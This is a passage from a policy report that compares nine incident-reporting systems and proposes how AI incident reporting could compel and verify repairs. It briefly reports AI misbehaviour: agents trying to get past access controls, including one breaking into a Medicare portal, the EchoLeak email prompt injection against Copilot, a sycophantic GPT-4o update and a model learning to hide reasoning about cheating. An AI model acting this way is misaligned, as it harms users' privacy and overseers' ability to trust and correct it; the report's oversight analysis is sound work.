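Hospitals' experience supports Thierer's worry about useless information, and AI companies could produce far more reports than hospitals. If a developer runs 2 billion training tasks and an agent tries to get past an access control in one of every million, there will be 2,000 attempts. Most will fail harmlessly, like the one at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. A regulator that received a separate report for each attempt would struggle to spot the one that mattered. This is a reason to group attempts by failure mode and report each group once, with a count, not to leave near misses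 out.

Jeanmarie takes the opposite view of lawsuits from Thierer, arguing that a company that took part in industry-wide reporting, learned from other companies' incidents and made improvements would have written proof that it had acted reasonably. This is true if the company makes the improvements, but if it reports a fault and doesn't fix it, the report would be evidence against it. This legal risk may be a useful effect of reporting, but it won't persuade companies to report voluntarily.

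Ben Colman, who runs a company that detects deepfakes, supports disclosure and says that when organisations hide a security breach, only the attackers know about it. McGregor, who also supports disclosure, argues that good government statistics would help responsible companies, because without those statistics the public will blame the whole industry for the harm done by its worst member.

The Medicare breach caused no deaths and disrupted no critical infrastructure, so even under Jeanmarie's broader plan OpenAI could have chosen whether to report it. Thierer's narrower approach might have made reporting compulsory, if the listed capabilities included breaking into computers without human direction. A rule based on what the AI did can cover dangerous events that happen to do little damage, which a rule based on harm would miss.

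*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes defining incidents without waiting for harm. Before releasing a powerful model, a company would write a "national security case", a structured argument that the model doesn't pose a serious threat, with evidence for each claim. An incident would be any event that weakens one of the claims. Suppose a company claims that its model can't help someone without security training break into a realistic computer network. If a student with no such training did so with the model's help, the company would have to report it, even if the student took nothing.

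The company would have 24 hours to notify a government agency, which could coordinate an emergency response and get enough access to the model to investigate the cause. The agency could then require every relevant AI company to improve its safeguards, not just the one that reported the incident. Ortega's proposal, modelled partly on aviation, is the only American one described here that would let an agency compel a fix.

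The proposal shares a weakness with California's safety frameworks, because companies would write the claims against which their incidents are judged. A company that claimed little would have little to report, unless the agency could reject a weak case. Ortega limits the plan to extreme threats to national security, so it would not cover everyday chatbot failures. The plan also covers only models released to the public, so it would have excluded the agent that broke into the Medicare portal. Ortega notes that companies could in principle write the same kind of case for models they use internally.

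## What the nine systems have in common and where they differ

Most AI incident laws require a report but leave the fix to the developer. Several older systems give regulators more formal power, but the company usually decides what to fix and when. The table covers each of the nine systems from the first report to the check on the fix. It describes usual practice, except in the row for the AI laws, which are so new that the row mostly describes their rules.

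| System | Who reports | Is exposure known? | Who looks for patterns | Who finds causes | Who can order a fix | Does a deadline run? | Who checks the result | Where it most often breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital incidents (England) | Staff | Only as a national total | Hospitals, NHS England | Hospitals; a national investigator in a few cases | Hospital managers | Not for the fix | Rarely anyone | Between the findings and the fix |
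| Medical devices | Manufacturers, mostly | Rarely | Manufacturers, FDA | Manufacturers | FDA, which last did so in 1992 | For reports only | Manufacturers; FDA audits some recalls | In the manufacturer's complaint files |
| Drugs | Manufacturers, doctors, patients | Not in the database | FDA | FDA, companies, researchers | FDA, for labels | Yes, once the FDA notifies the company | Researchers, occasionally | After the warning, if prescribing stays the same |
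| Vehicle defects | Owners, manufacturers | Number of vehicles | NHTSA | Manufacturers, NHTSA | NHTSA, if it can prove its case in court | Targets that NHTSA usually misses | Manufacturers count repairs | Between the signal and an investigation |
| Aviation | Pilots, controllers, airlines | Number of flights | Airlines, NASA, FAA | NTSB, after accidents | FAA | Yes, for directives and for replies to the NTSB | FAA inspectors; NTSB judges the FAA's replies | When the FAA has to act before an accident |
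| Software vulnerabilities | Researchers, software companies | Number of machines, from scans | CISA | Software companies | CISA, for federal agencies only | Yes, for urgent flaws | CISA, by scanning | At organisations with no duty to act |
| Automated driving | Manufacturers, operators | Not in the crash reports | NHTSA | Companies; sometimes the NTSB | NHTSA; California can suspend permits | For reports only | NHTSA, often months later | When the first fix misses some of the causes |
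| Public AI databases | Journalists, volunteers | No | Editors, researchers | Usually nobody | Nobody | No | Nobody | After publication |
| AI incident laws | Developers | No | Government offices | Developers | EU authorities; nobody under the state laws | For reports; in the EU also for ordered repairs | Nobody has to | At the definition of an incident |

The systems fail at different stages, but none has a complete way to check that a reported problem has been fixed. CISA comes closest because its scans can find machines that still lack an update.

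Exposure data is often missing or too general to be useful. The NHS has about 600 million patient interactions a year, according to Clinical Services Journal's *Do we need to review our approach to patient safety*. That works out at roughly one incident report for every 190 interactions, but neither figure helps calculate how often nurses pick up the wrong vial of heparin.

In most of the systems, the people looking for the cause work for the organisation that would have to pay for the repair. There is a practical reason for this, as *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out: an AI developer has complete documentation of its system and knows which tools the system can use. But Ansari argues that aviation depends on keeping operators, regulators and investigators separate, because otherwise companies tend to suppress reports or regulators politicise them. The Washington collision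 supports this, since the FAA was both directing the traffic and overseeing its own work. Separation isn't enough, though. England has an independent investigator for hospitals, but its recommendations are added to a long backlog of others.

### More reports do not mean more fixes

Three of the databases receive similar numbers of reports each year. The NHS receives about 3.2 million, the FDA's device database 2 to 4 million, and its drug database more than 2 million. The FDA acted on 78% of the drug signals it resolved, but it identified the problem behind only 4% of device recalls, and an official review found that patient safety in the NHS had improved only slightly. These outcomes are hard to compare, but the number of reports doesn't explain why they differ.

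Two much smaller collections differ even more in whether anyone must act on an entry. Federal agencies must address any flaw on CISA's list of exploited flaws that affects their systems, but no one has to act on an entry in the AI Incident Database. CISA's list had over 1,200 entries in March 2026, according to *KEVGraph* (2026). The AI Incident Database had 657 incidents in May 2024, according to *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025), and 1,460 in 2026.

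CISA's list is short partly because each entry is a failure mode. A flaw gets one entry even if it affects 100,000 machines, whereas 100,000 hospital falls produce 100,000 reports. *Motivations for Incident Reporting* warns that many reports just remind staff of hazards they already understand and find hard to avoid, and that the money spent on reporting might do more good if spent directly on safety.

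### What goes with repairs

The better-performing systems tend to combine four features, each of which has failed on its own: someone who must respond, a deadline that starts automatically, an authority that can compel action in practice, and a check after the repair.

An agency may have a power that is too cumbersome to use. FDA officials told GAO that taking control of a voluntary recall would require the long procedure for a mandatory one, so they negotiate with the manufacturer instead. An agency may also fail to use a power that is workable. The FAA could have moved the helicopter route at Washington, but nobody at the agency was required to respond to the controllers who proposed the move.

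Identifying the responsible company doesn't guarantee an answer either. The AI Incident Database often names the developer, and developers hardly ever respond.

Deadlines also fail if nobody enforces them. Federal rules give NHTSA 120 days from receiving a petition for a defect investigation to tell the petitioner whether it will open one. The Transportation Department's inspector general found in *NHTSA Has Not Fully Established and Applied Its Risk-Based Process* (2023) that NHTSA took 331 days to grant one petition and 695 days to deny another. CISA's deadlines work better, probably because the agency monitors them continuously, whereas an audit uncovered NHTSA's delays.

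CISA can also set strict deadlines because they apply to few flaws. CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* reports that at one large agency CISA examined, 1% of flaws would need repair within three days under the new directive, while 60% could wait for the next system upgrade. But Tod Beardsley, who used to run the list, doubts that more than a hundred agencies can meet a three-day deadline.

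Checks after a repair are rare, but they can find problems quickly. NHTSA had doubts about Tesla's Autopilot recall within five months. The new directive requires agencies to keep their systems open to CISA's scans and to confirm every quarter which internet addresses and domain names they expose (CISA, 2026). Hospitals are far behind. In 2025, English health bodies were still planning to pilot a hub for tracking safety recommendations, according to *Mental health inpatient settings* by HSSIB, the national investigator. Finding a failed repair doesn't by itself oblige anyone to fix it, so checkers also need the power to require another repair.

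CISA's list is the only system with all four features, and it has them only for federal agencies. It is probably the most effective of the nine, though the others are not very effective. Agencies still miss many of their deadlines, and Edwards found that organisations in general fixed an average of 40% of listed flaws on time.

### How companies respond to reported faults

Companies in very different industries respond to faults in much the same ways, usually because it saves them money or trouble.

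A company that reports late or leaves something out postpones the cost of a recall and keeps evidence from people who might sue. Philips held back thousands of complaints about its foam, and Cruise didn't mention that its car had dragged a pedestrian. Wei and Heim cite research suggesting that firms worried about lawsuits may deliberately keep fewer records, and that manufacturers have used confidential settlements to keep defects out of public view. Concealment can be very expensive if it is discovered. The inspector general told the Senate that Toyota forfeited $1.2 billion for hiding information about defects from NHTSA.

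Blaming the user shifts both the work of fixing a failure and the legal responsibility for it to someone else. When a program for predicting sepsis performed badly, its developer said hospitals could tailor it to their own practice. Users do sometimes share the blame, and NHTSA found that attentive drivers could have seen the hazard in many Autopilot crashes. But a company that knows its customers will be inattentive can still design its product to account for that.

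A warning is usually cheaper than a redesign, and it lets the company keep selling the product. GM sent its dealers a bulletin about the ignition switch after rejecting a change to the key that would have cost less than a dollar a car.

Companies also prefer to choose their own remedy because they can then limit its cost and publicity. Tesla's Autopilot update included a safeguard that drivers could switch off. GAO describes manufacturers that thought telling doctors about a recall was enough, when the FDA also wanted them to contact patients. In another case, the FDA wanted a public announcement and the manufacturer did not. The agency can then issue its own warning, but patients may get two different accounts of the danger.

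Some carmakers gave NHTSA misleading answers and denied that defects existed, according to a study cited by Wei and Heim. One of them later recalled its vehicles for the same faults NHTSA had identified.

However, companies often act before a regulator makes them. Manufacturers start nearly all device recalls themselves. NHTSA oversaw 966 recalls in 2019, when it was opening only about 17 preliminary evaluations a year. Merck withdrew rofecoxib after its own trial showed the danger, and Microsoft fixed its Exchange flaw nine weeks before CISA listed it.

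These cases raise doubts about the view that companies fix faults only when forced to. Some companies may have acted because they expected an order, and others because they worried about their reputation or lawsuits, or wanted to stop hurting people. A count of voluntary recalls can't show which motive applied. The case for compulsion rests mainly on the faults that companies knew about and didn't fix.

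### Other explanations

Staff shortages make it harder for agencies to check repairs, but they only partly explain why reported problems go unfixed. The FDA skips audits because it lacks people, and a hiring freeze in early 2025 stopped it from filling three more recall posts. Behm (2026) told Congress that the FAA has too few inspectors to complete all its required inspections. But NHTSA's defects office hired many more people without opening more investigations. Hiring also doesn't prevent agencies from losing track of a problem when someone leaves. This happened at NHTSA with the GM airbags, and Behm describes similar delays after managers changed at the FAA office that oversees the airline SkyWest.

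Political will probably explains some of the variation over time. According to Sidley's *Open for Business*, NHTSA opened one investigation in the first two months of the second Trump administration, then 28 between mid-March and the end of November 2025. It had opened 21 in the same months of 2024. The law hadn't changed, so the agency's leaders must have considerable discretion. That discretion supports the case for automatic deadlines, although a new administration can rewrite those too.

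Fear of lawsuits can't easily explain the differences between devices, drugs and vehicles, because manufacturers in all three industries can be sued. It may explain much more where no regulator can order a repair. Legal action was one of the few things that led organisations to change after incidents recorded in the public AI databases.

The most serious rival explanation is that the systems with the best records may just have the easiest problems to fix. CISA lists a flaw only if a remedy exists, and changing a drug label can be as simple as adding a sentence. To stop staff from mixing up patients, a hospital has to change how hundreds of people work. But many easy repairs don't happen. GM could have changed its keys for very little money, and most organisations missed the deadline for the Exchange flaw even though they only had to install an update.

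The best answer to this objection is that federal agencies met CISA's deadlines more often than organisations that were free to ignore them, although the same updates were available to both. *CVEs With a CVSS Score Greater Than or Equal to 9* provides weaker evidence. It found faster repairs in regulated sectors such as health care and telecommunications and suggests that regulation is the reason, but hospitals and phone companies differ from other organisations in many other ways.

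### How much nine cases can establish

The nine systems are not a random sample. This report includes several because investigators documented their failures in detail, and aviation because so many people recommend copying it. A system that quietly repaired faults for 30 years would have attracted fewer audits and journalists.

Nine systems are also too few to separate the effects of the four features, which can be present or absent in 16 combinations. The systems aren't fully independent either, since the FDA runs two and NHTSA runs two. Nobody publishes the share of known failure modes that each system has removed, the figure that would allow a fair comparison.

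Copying a design from one industry to another has also gone badly. The US Federal Railroad Administration modelled a confidential reporting system on aviation's and had NASA run it, as NASA does for aviation. Wei and Heim report that only 23 of 800 railroad companies took part, and that some later left because they thought it was ineffective. The results were very different despite similar rules and the same operator, so something else about aviation must matter, perhaps the unions that help run some of its other reporting programmes.

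### Harm that reporting may prevent

Someone who runs an incident database could object that counting fixes misses the database's main benefit. A company that expects its failures to become public may design a safer product from the start, and recall counts don't include the accidents this prevents. The fall in identity theft complaints under US data breach laws is evidence for this kind of effect. Wei and Heim also cite research in which product safety improved when the public could report problems to a regulator.

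This objection is a good reason not to call a database useless just because it leads to few recalls. But the evidence comes from systems that send reports to an attorney general or a regulator, who may be able to punish the company, so it doesn't establish that a volunteer database has the same deterrent effect. Deterrence also depends on companies expecting someone to find out, and for 11 years Philips had little reason to expect that.

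## Designing AI incident reporting that compels repair

CISA can scan a computer to see whether an agency has installed an update, but a scan cannot show that a chatbot has stopped inventing court cases, because a new version may still invent them, only less often. An AI reporting system would need everything that makes CISA's list work, plus a way to measure how often a model fails.

### What the published proposals leave out

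Most proposals focus on getting good reports. Wei and Heim set out seven choices designers face, from the system's goal to what happens after a report arrives. They compare the options without recommending a single system, and they don't propose a deadline for a fix, a test for closing a case or a rule for reopening one.

*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) proposes mandatory reports from companies, voluntary reports of incidents outside the mandate, and reports from the public. An independent agency would investigate significant incidents and make recommendations, but nobody would have to follow them. A later paper from CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that published the proposal, lists what each report should contain.

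*Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, by Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, describes the evidence investigators need to find a cause, but doesn't specify who must make the repair. Ortega's plan would let an agency order improvements, but only for extreme threats to national security, and its three phases don't include a test of whether the improvements worked.

Ten features would cover the whole path from report to checked fix. The evidence for them is uneven:

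| Feature | What it would require | Support so far |
|---|---|---|
| Grouping by failure mode | One file per fault, with a running count of incidents | CISA's list works this way; split files hid GM's switch defect |
| Reported exposure | Developers report how much people use the product | Arithmetic |
| Preserved logs and model versions | Companies keep the evidence | Recorders help in air crash investigations; little experience with AI |
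| Automatic threshold | A set level of harm or reports opens a case | Mostly argument |
| Named owner | One company answers for each file | Argument from cases that nobody owned |
| Deadline | The owner fixes the fault or publishes its reasons for not doing so | Federal agencies met CISA's deadlines more often than organisations free to ignore them |
| Independent investigator | Someone other than the owner can look for the cause | Mixed: useful in aviation, little visible effect in English hospitals |
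| Power to restrict a use | A regulator can switch off a function | A few cases, such as Cruise's permits |
| Closure test | The owner must prove the repair works | Mostly argument, because hardly anyone has tried it |
| Reopening | A closed file opens again if the failure returns | NHTSA's second inquiries into Tesla and Waymo |

### Turning 40 reports into one case

In a hypothetical example, a legal research chatbot has 20 million sessions a month, and its developer receives 40 reports a month of citations to cases that don't exist. If users report 5% of these errors, the chatbot makes 40 ÷ 0.05 = 800 a month, or 4 per 100,000 sessions.

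Grouping by failure mode would put all 40 reports in one file with one identifier. An engineer would reproduce the failure, record which model versions have it and add later reports to the count. The regulator would have one problem to follow instead of 480 reports a year. The main drawback is the time this would take the engineer, since an intermittent failure may need many attempts to reproduce.

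But an AI failure, unlike a rusting spring, may have no clear boundary. The chatbot might invent a case because its search found nothing, or because it garbled the name of a real one. A developer that could define its own failure modes might close the file on the search problem while lawyers kept receiving fake cases. Waymo's school bus recall seems to have similarly left other causes in place. It would be safer to open a file for the outcome, split it as engineers find separate causes, and keep the main file open until the outcome is rare enough.

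The developer would also report its 20 million sessions. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (2025), argue for an AI reporting system but acknowledge that it is hard to judge the size of a risk from reports without figures on use. Companies already have these figures, so reporting them would take little extra work. If they object that the numbers are commercially sensitive, the regulator could keep them confidential and publish only the rate.

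It is harder to choose which sessions to count. If only 200,000 of the 20 million sessions involve a request for case law, the chatbot invents a citation in 1 of every 250 such sessions. A developer that reported only the rate across all 20 million would make a serious fault look trivial, so it should have to break its figures down by type of use. Even then, regulators would have to devise their own way to compare the figures over time, because Mengesha and colleagues find no agreement on how to do this for AI incident data.

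An automatic threshold would determine when reports become a case that someone has to answer. NHTSA's managers had discretion over whether to investigate GM's airbags, and twice they decided not to. With a threshold, one credible report of a death could open a case immediately, while less serious failures would open one only after reports reached a set rate or rose unusually.

Suppose an analyst tests the reports every week for an unusual rise, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 93% (1 − 0.95^52). Sequential tests solve this by keeping the overall chance low however often the analyst looks. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (2025) applies them to individual reports to detect whether a system harms some groups disproportionately, and suggests that similar systems could detect other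 problems. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) pairs the alarm with an administrator who is responsible for acting on it.

The number of reports can also rise because of a news story or a lawsuit, and every false alarm takes up investigators' time. Crossing the threshold should therefore oblige the company to investigate and reply, without presuming that the product has become worse. A threshold is useless if people have nowhere to report. Wei and Heim note that some model developers had no channel for users to report harm, although China requires AI providers to offer one.

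### Keeping the evidence

To find out why the chatbot invented a case, an investigator needs the user's question, the search results, the model's reasoning and answer, and the exact version of the model. Ezell and colleagues recommend that companies store all of this by default for an initial period, and longer if an investigation begins or the product does something risky, such as making purchases. They also want companies to keep a log of what changed in each new version.

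The length of that period matters because incidents can take weeks to find. Ezell and colleagues report that Anthropic kept conversations for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its policies. OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the Medicare breach in its own records. With a delay that long, a company that deleted such records after 30 days would have erased them before it found the breach.

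*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) proposes that investigators collect the most perishable evidence first. It also follows one incident through investigations by the company using the AI, the model's developer and an outside regulator, and finds that what each can conclude depends on its access. In the legal example, where a chatbot invented a case, a regulator with no special access could only repeat the question and see whether the chatbot invented another. The law firm would have its own prompts and the chatbot's answers, but only the developer could examine the model.

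Privacy is a serious objection to keeping logs. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, crimes and divorces, and Sidhu and colleagues warn that privacy risks can remain after a company removes names. Some business customers also have agreements that the developer will store nothing, which leaves no log to examine. A reasonable compromise is to keep full logs for reported sessions and delete most others on the normal schedule. Keeping old model versions raises fewer privacy concerns because they are mostly software and numbers, not customers' conversations, and a developer needs them to compare failure rates before and after a repair.

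Bommasani and colleagues list low cost as an advantage of incident reporting, because a company pays only when something goes wrong. Preserving evidence is an exception, since the company has to store it before anyone knows whether it will matter.

### One owner and a clock

Suppose the chatbot belongs to a small legal software company that rents its model from a large developer. The software company blames the model, the developer blames the search tool, and both say lawyers should check their citations. Each may be partly right, but without a rule for who must fix the problem, the incident report could pass among all three without producing a repair.

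Under the simplest rule, the company that offers the product to the public would own the file. It could transfer the file to the developer only if the developer accepted it or the regulator agreed. It could never transfer the file to the user, although it could argue publicly that user error was the main cause. People tend to complain to the business they dealt with, so the owner would often be the first to hear about a problem.

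This is hard on small companies, which may be responsible for faults they can't repair. But they can still change supplier, add a citation checker or switch off a function. The developer should also have to respond when a customer sends it evidence of a fault in the model, because the same fault may affect thousands of other products.

Once a case opens, the owner would have a set time to repair the fault or explain publicly why it won't. The deadline is a matter of judgement, but a regulator might allow 15 days to contain a failure that could kill someone and 90 days to deal with most others. Owners should be able to decline a repair because some repairs do more harm than good. For example, a developer might be able to stop all invented citations by making its chatbot refuse every legal question. A developer that declined would have to give its reasons under its own name, much as the Department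 of Transportation must when it rejects an NTSB recommendation.

Deadlines can also lead to careless repairs. Ezell and colleagues describe an April 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering. OpenAI concluded that several changes that had each looked beneficial may together have caused the problem. Ezell and colleagues also cite research in which penalising a model for reasoning about cheating taught it to hide the behaviour. A developer in a hurry could easily produce a chatbot that invents fewer cases but misquotes more real ones.

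Containment and repair should have separate deadlines. The owner could meet the containment deadline by disabling citations, or by showing only those that match a court database, and would then have time to test the repair for new failures. A company with hundreds of open files would still struggle, as organisations already do with software flaws, so the short deadlines should apply to few of those files.

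### Investigators and restrictions

Owners have a reason to find a cause that is cheap to fix. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell and colleagues describe a flaw called EchoLeak in Microsoft's 365 Copilot assistant. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made Copilot reveal private information, even if the user did nothing. Microsoft addressed the flaw after researchers reported it, but the paper explains that outsiders would need activity logs, the model's reasoning and records of the patch to judge whether the repair was adequate.

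An independent investigator would need a legal right to that material. The EU has a panel of scientific experts, but *The Law of Stop* (2026) notes that the panel can only raise concerns and can't itself compel a company to provide access or act on its findings. Connecticut plans a pilot from 2027 to 2030 in which up to five independent organisations may assess AI models. Participation is voluntary, so these organisations won't be able to compel access to the models of companies that don't take part. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that EU rules require providers of AI systems to investigate an incident but don't specifically require them to report what they found.

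Good investigators are expensive. Gailmard and colleagues note that the US AI Safety Institute had a budget of $10 million in fiscal year 2024, while Amazon invested $4 billion in Anthropic. They suggest using universities and cite RADAR, a project begun in 1998 in which academic researchers investigated drug reactions. It found reactions that trials and ordinary reporting had missed, and led to FDA warnings and label changes. However, RADAR's researchers could study patients without a drug company's permission, whereas an AI investigator needs the developer's records.

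An investigator should also take few cases. Experience in England's hospitals suggests that recommendations pile up if nobody has to act on them, so each finding should go into the relevant file, where the owner's deadline applies.

If the owner misses its deadline, a regulator needs some power short of banning the product. It could order the chatbot to stop citing cases while the rest of the service keeps running. Much of the technology for such controls already exists. Ansari examined 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict AI systems in use and found that 15 rely on technology that major providers already use commercially, although not all would withstand a determined opponent.

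A restriction may push people towards something worse. Someone who can't afford a lawyer might switch to a chatbot that invents more cases, or go to court with no research. Before restricting a product, the regulator should compare its failure rate with those of the alternatives, which it can do only if they all report exposure. It could also put an expiry date on the restriction, so that a temporary precaution doesn't become permanent through neglect.

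### Proving that the repair works

The legal chatbot's developer now releases a new version and announces that it has fixed the problem. Reports fall from 40 a month to 20. If users still report 5% of events, events have fallen from 800 a month to 400. But users may be reporting a smaller share, perhaps because they have grown used to fake citations or because the developer has moved the reporting button. If that share has also halved, to 2.5%, there are still 20 ÷ 0.025 = 800 events a month.

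A closure test avoids this uncertainty by checking sessions directly. Suppose the regulator wants evidence that the failure rate is now below 1 per 100,000. If the rate were exactly 1 per 100,000, the chance of finding no failures in 300,000 independent sessions would be 0.99999^300,000, or about 5%. Finding none would therefore put the rate below that threshold with 95% confidence. At the old rate of 4 per 100,000, the same number of sessions would contain about 12 failures on average.

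This is a harsh test for a good repair. Suppose the new version has a true rate of 0.5 per 100,000, half the permitted maximum. It would still produce 1.5 failures on average in 300,000 sessions, and would have only a 22% chance of producing none. A larger sample could allow a few failures and still meet the same standard of proof:

| Sessions checked | Failures allowed | Chance that a version with 0.5 failures per 100,000 passes |
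|---|---|---|
| 300,000 | 0 | 22% |
| 1 million | 4 | 44% |
| 2 million | 12 | 79% |

The developer should choose one of these before the test begins. If it could keep adding sessions until the numbers looked good, the 95% would mean very little.

Citations are unusually easy to check because software can look up each case in a court database. People spending five minutes on each session would need 25,000 hours to check 300,000 sessions. If the software catches only 90% of invented cases, the developer needs about 333,000 clean sessions instead of 300,000.

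The sessions must also be independent and resemble real use. A test that runs 3,000 questions 100 times each produces 300,000 answers, but it will miss failures on an obscure point of state law if none of the questions covers it. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) proposes that developers who report no failures should state what counts as one trial, how many they ran, how many failed, how many answers they generated per question and how closely the test matches real use. Its review of nine public documents about leading models found only one result that gave the exact numbers of both failures and trials. None of the documents explained how far the trials depended on one another.

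Someone other than the developer should choose the test sessions and keep them secret, or the developer could train the model to pass. Popchanovska and colleagues cite researchers who argue that a common training method, rewarding answers people like, may hide bad behaviour without eliminating it. A good test would therefore use different wordings of the same request, including some that nobody had reported.

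Random sampling is impractical for very rare failures. To show that a failure happens less than once in 10 million sessions, the developer would need 30 million sessions without one. If a failure is that rare but deadly, it is better to recreate the conditions that cause it, for example by testing agents that break into servers on a copy of the Medicare portal. Such a test can show whether the model still fails under those conditions, though it may not show how often the failure occurs in ordinary use.

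### When the failure comes back

A car part that breaks again after a recall is good evidence of a bad repair. But a chatbot that has just passed the test of its repair may still invent some citations, so one more fake citation is not good evidence that the repair failed. If it invents one in every 100,000 sessions, 20 million sessions a month would produce 200 fake citations, and about 10 reports if users report 5% of them.

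The trigger for reopening the file has to be higher than that. If reports arrive at random and average 10 a month, a month with 20 or more would occur by chance about once in 24 years. So 20 reports in a month, which looked like progress after the first announcement, would now be a good reason to reopen the file. The trigger would fail if people stopped reporting, so the developer should also repeat the closure test whenever it releases a new model.

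Repeating the test on each new model shows whether an old fault has come back, and this is worth the small effort when software can run the test overnight. Developers release new models often and will complain that incident files never close. That complaint is reasonable if the test needs human reviewers.

### Candour, publicity and lawsuits

In a survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if lawyers couldn't obtain the reports for a lawsuit. Stated intentions are weak evidence, but this result fits aviation's experience with confidential reporting.

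Wei and Heim suggest separate systems for learning and enforcement, which would help here. Staff would report in confidence to a body with no power to punish, and only companies' case reports to the regulator would start the deadline. A confidential report must not count as a case report, or companies would use the confidential channel to hide serious incidents. If the confidential reports revealed a dangerous failure mode, the body could describe it to the regulator without identifying who reported it.

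AI engineers might well distrust this arrangement. Aviation has many thousands of pilots, but only a few companies make the most capable AI models, so colleagues could often guess who had reported a particular failure. A second channel would also add to the many reporting requirements that already exist. Wei and Heim note that 22 US federal agencies have at least 45 requirements for reporting cybersecurity incidents, some of which duplicate each other. Gailmard and colleagues would send AI incidents through existing systems where possible, so a failure in a medical device would still go to the FDA.

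Gailmard and colleagues also suggest protecting companies from punishment if they report promptly and openly, unless they were wilfully negligent. That protection should end when the deadline for the fix passes. Otherwise a company could report a fault, leave it unfixed and keep its protection.

Lawsuits need a similar compromise. The regulator could publish a description of each failure mode, its rate, the owner, the deadline and the result of the closure test. Courts could still obtain the company's logs, but not its engineers' analysis of the cause. Families suing over a death would lose some of their best evidence, and they might reasonably find that unacceptable. But without this protection, a company that fears a lawsuit may never write the analysis, so the families might not have it anyway. The regulator would also need to withhold the details of security flaws until they are repaired,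 because publishing them sooner would help attackers.

### Models that nobody can recall

Everything so far assumes that the owner can change the product, but that isn't true of open-weight models, which anyone can download. Ansari notes, however, that controls on the platform running a model can remain in place after further training has removed the model's own safeguards.

The duties would therefore have to fall on whoever offers the model to the public, such as a cloud company or the legal software firm. They could meet a deadline by installing the new version or blocking the function. The original developer would still have to investigate, release a repair and warn known users. None of this would repair an old version running on someone's home computer. That may not matter much when a failure is merely annoying, but for dangerous failures it is an argument for stricter testing before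 release.

### Floods of machine-written reports

AI agents could be a useful source of incident reports. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) proposes that they file reports themselves, because developers may not be able to see what an agent's actions lead to elsewhere. The paper also warns that any such system needs a way to filter out floods of spurious reports. One faulty transaction might prompt 2,000 agents to file complaints, or a competitor might have its agents send 10,000 invented complaints to trigger an investigation.

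Grouping by failure mode would keep the 2,000 reports in one file, but they would still distort a threshold based on the number of reports. A better system would count separate sessions. OpenAI already lets users attach a conversation's identifier to their feedback, which helps the company find the relevant logs. If every report included an identifier, software could merge duplicates and reject complaints about sessions that never took place.

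But that would exclude people who were harmed by someone else's use of AI. A tenant whose landlord's lawyer cites an invented case has no session to identify, and neither does a pedestrian hit by a driverless car. Their reports would need a separate queue, with people to read them.
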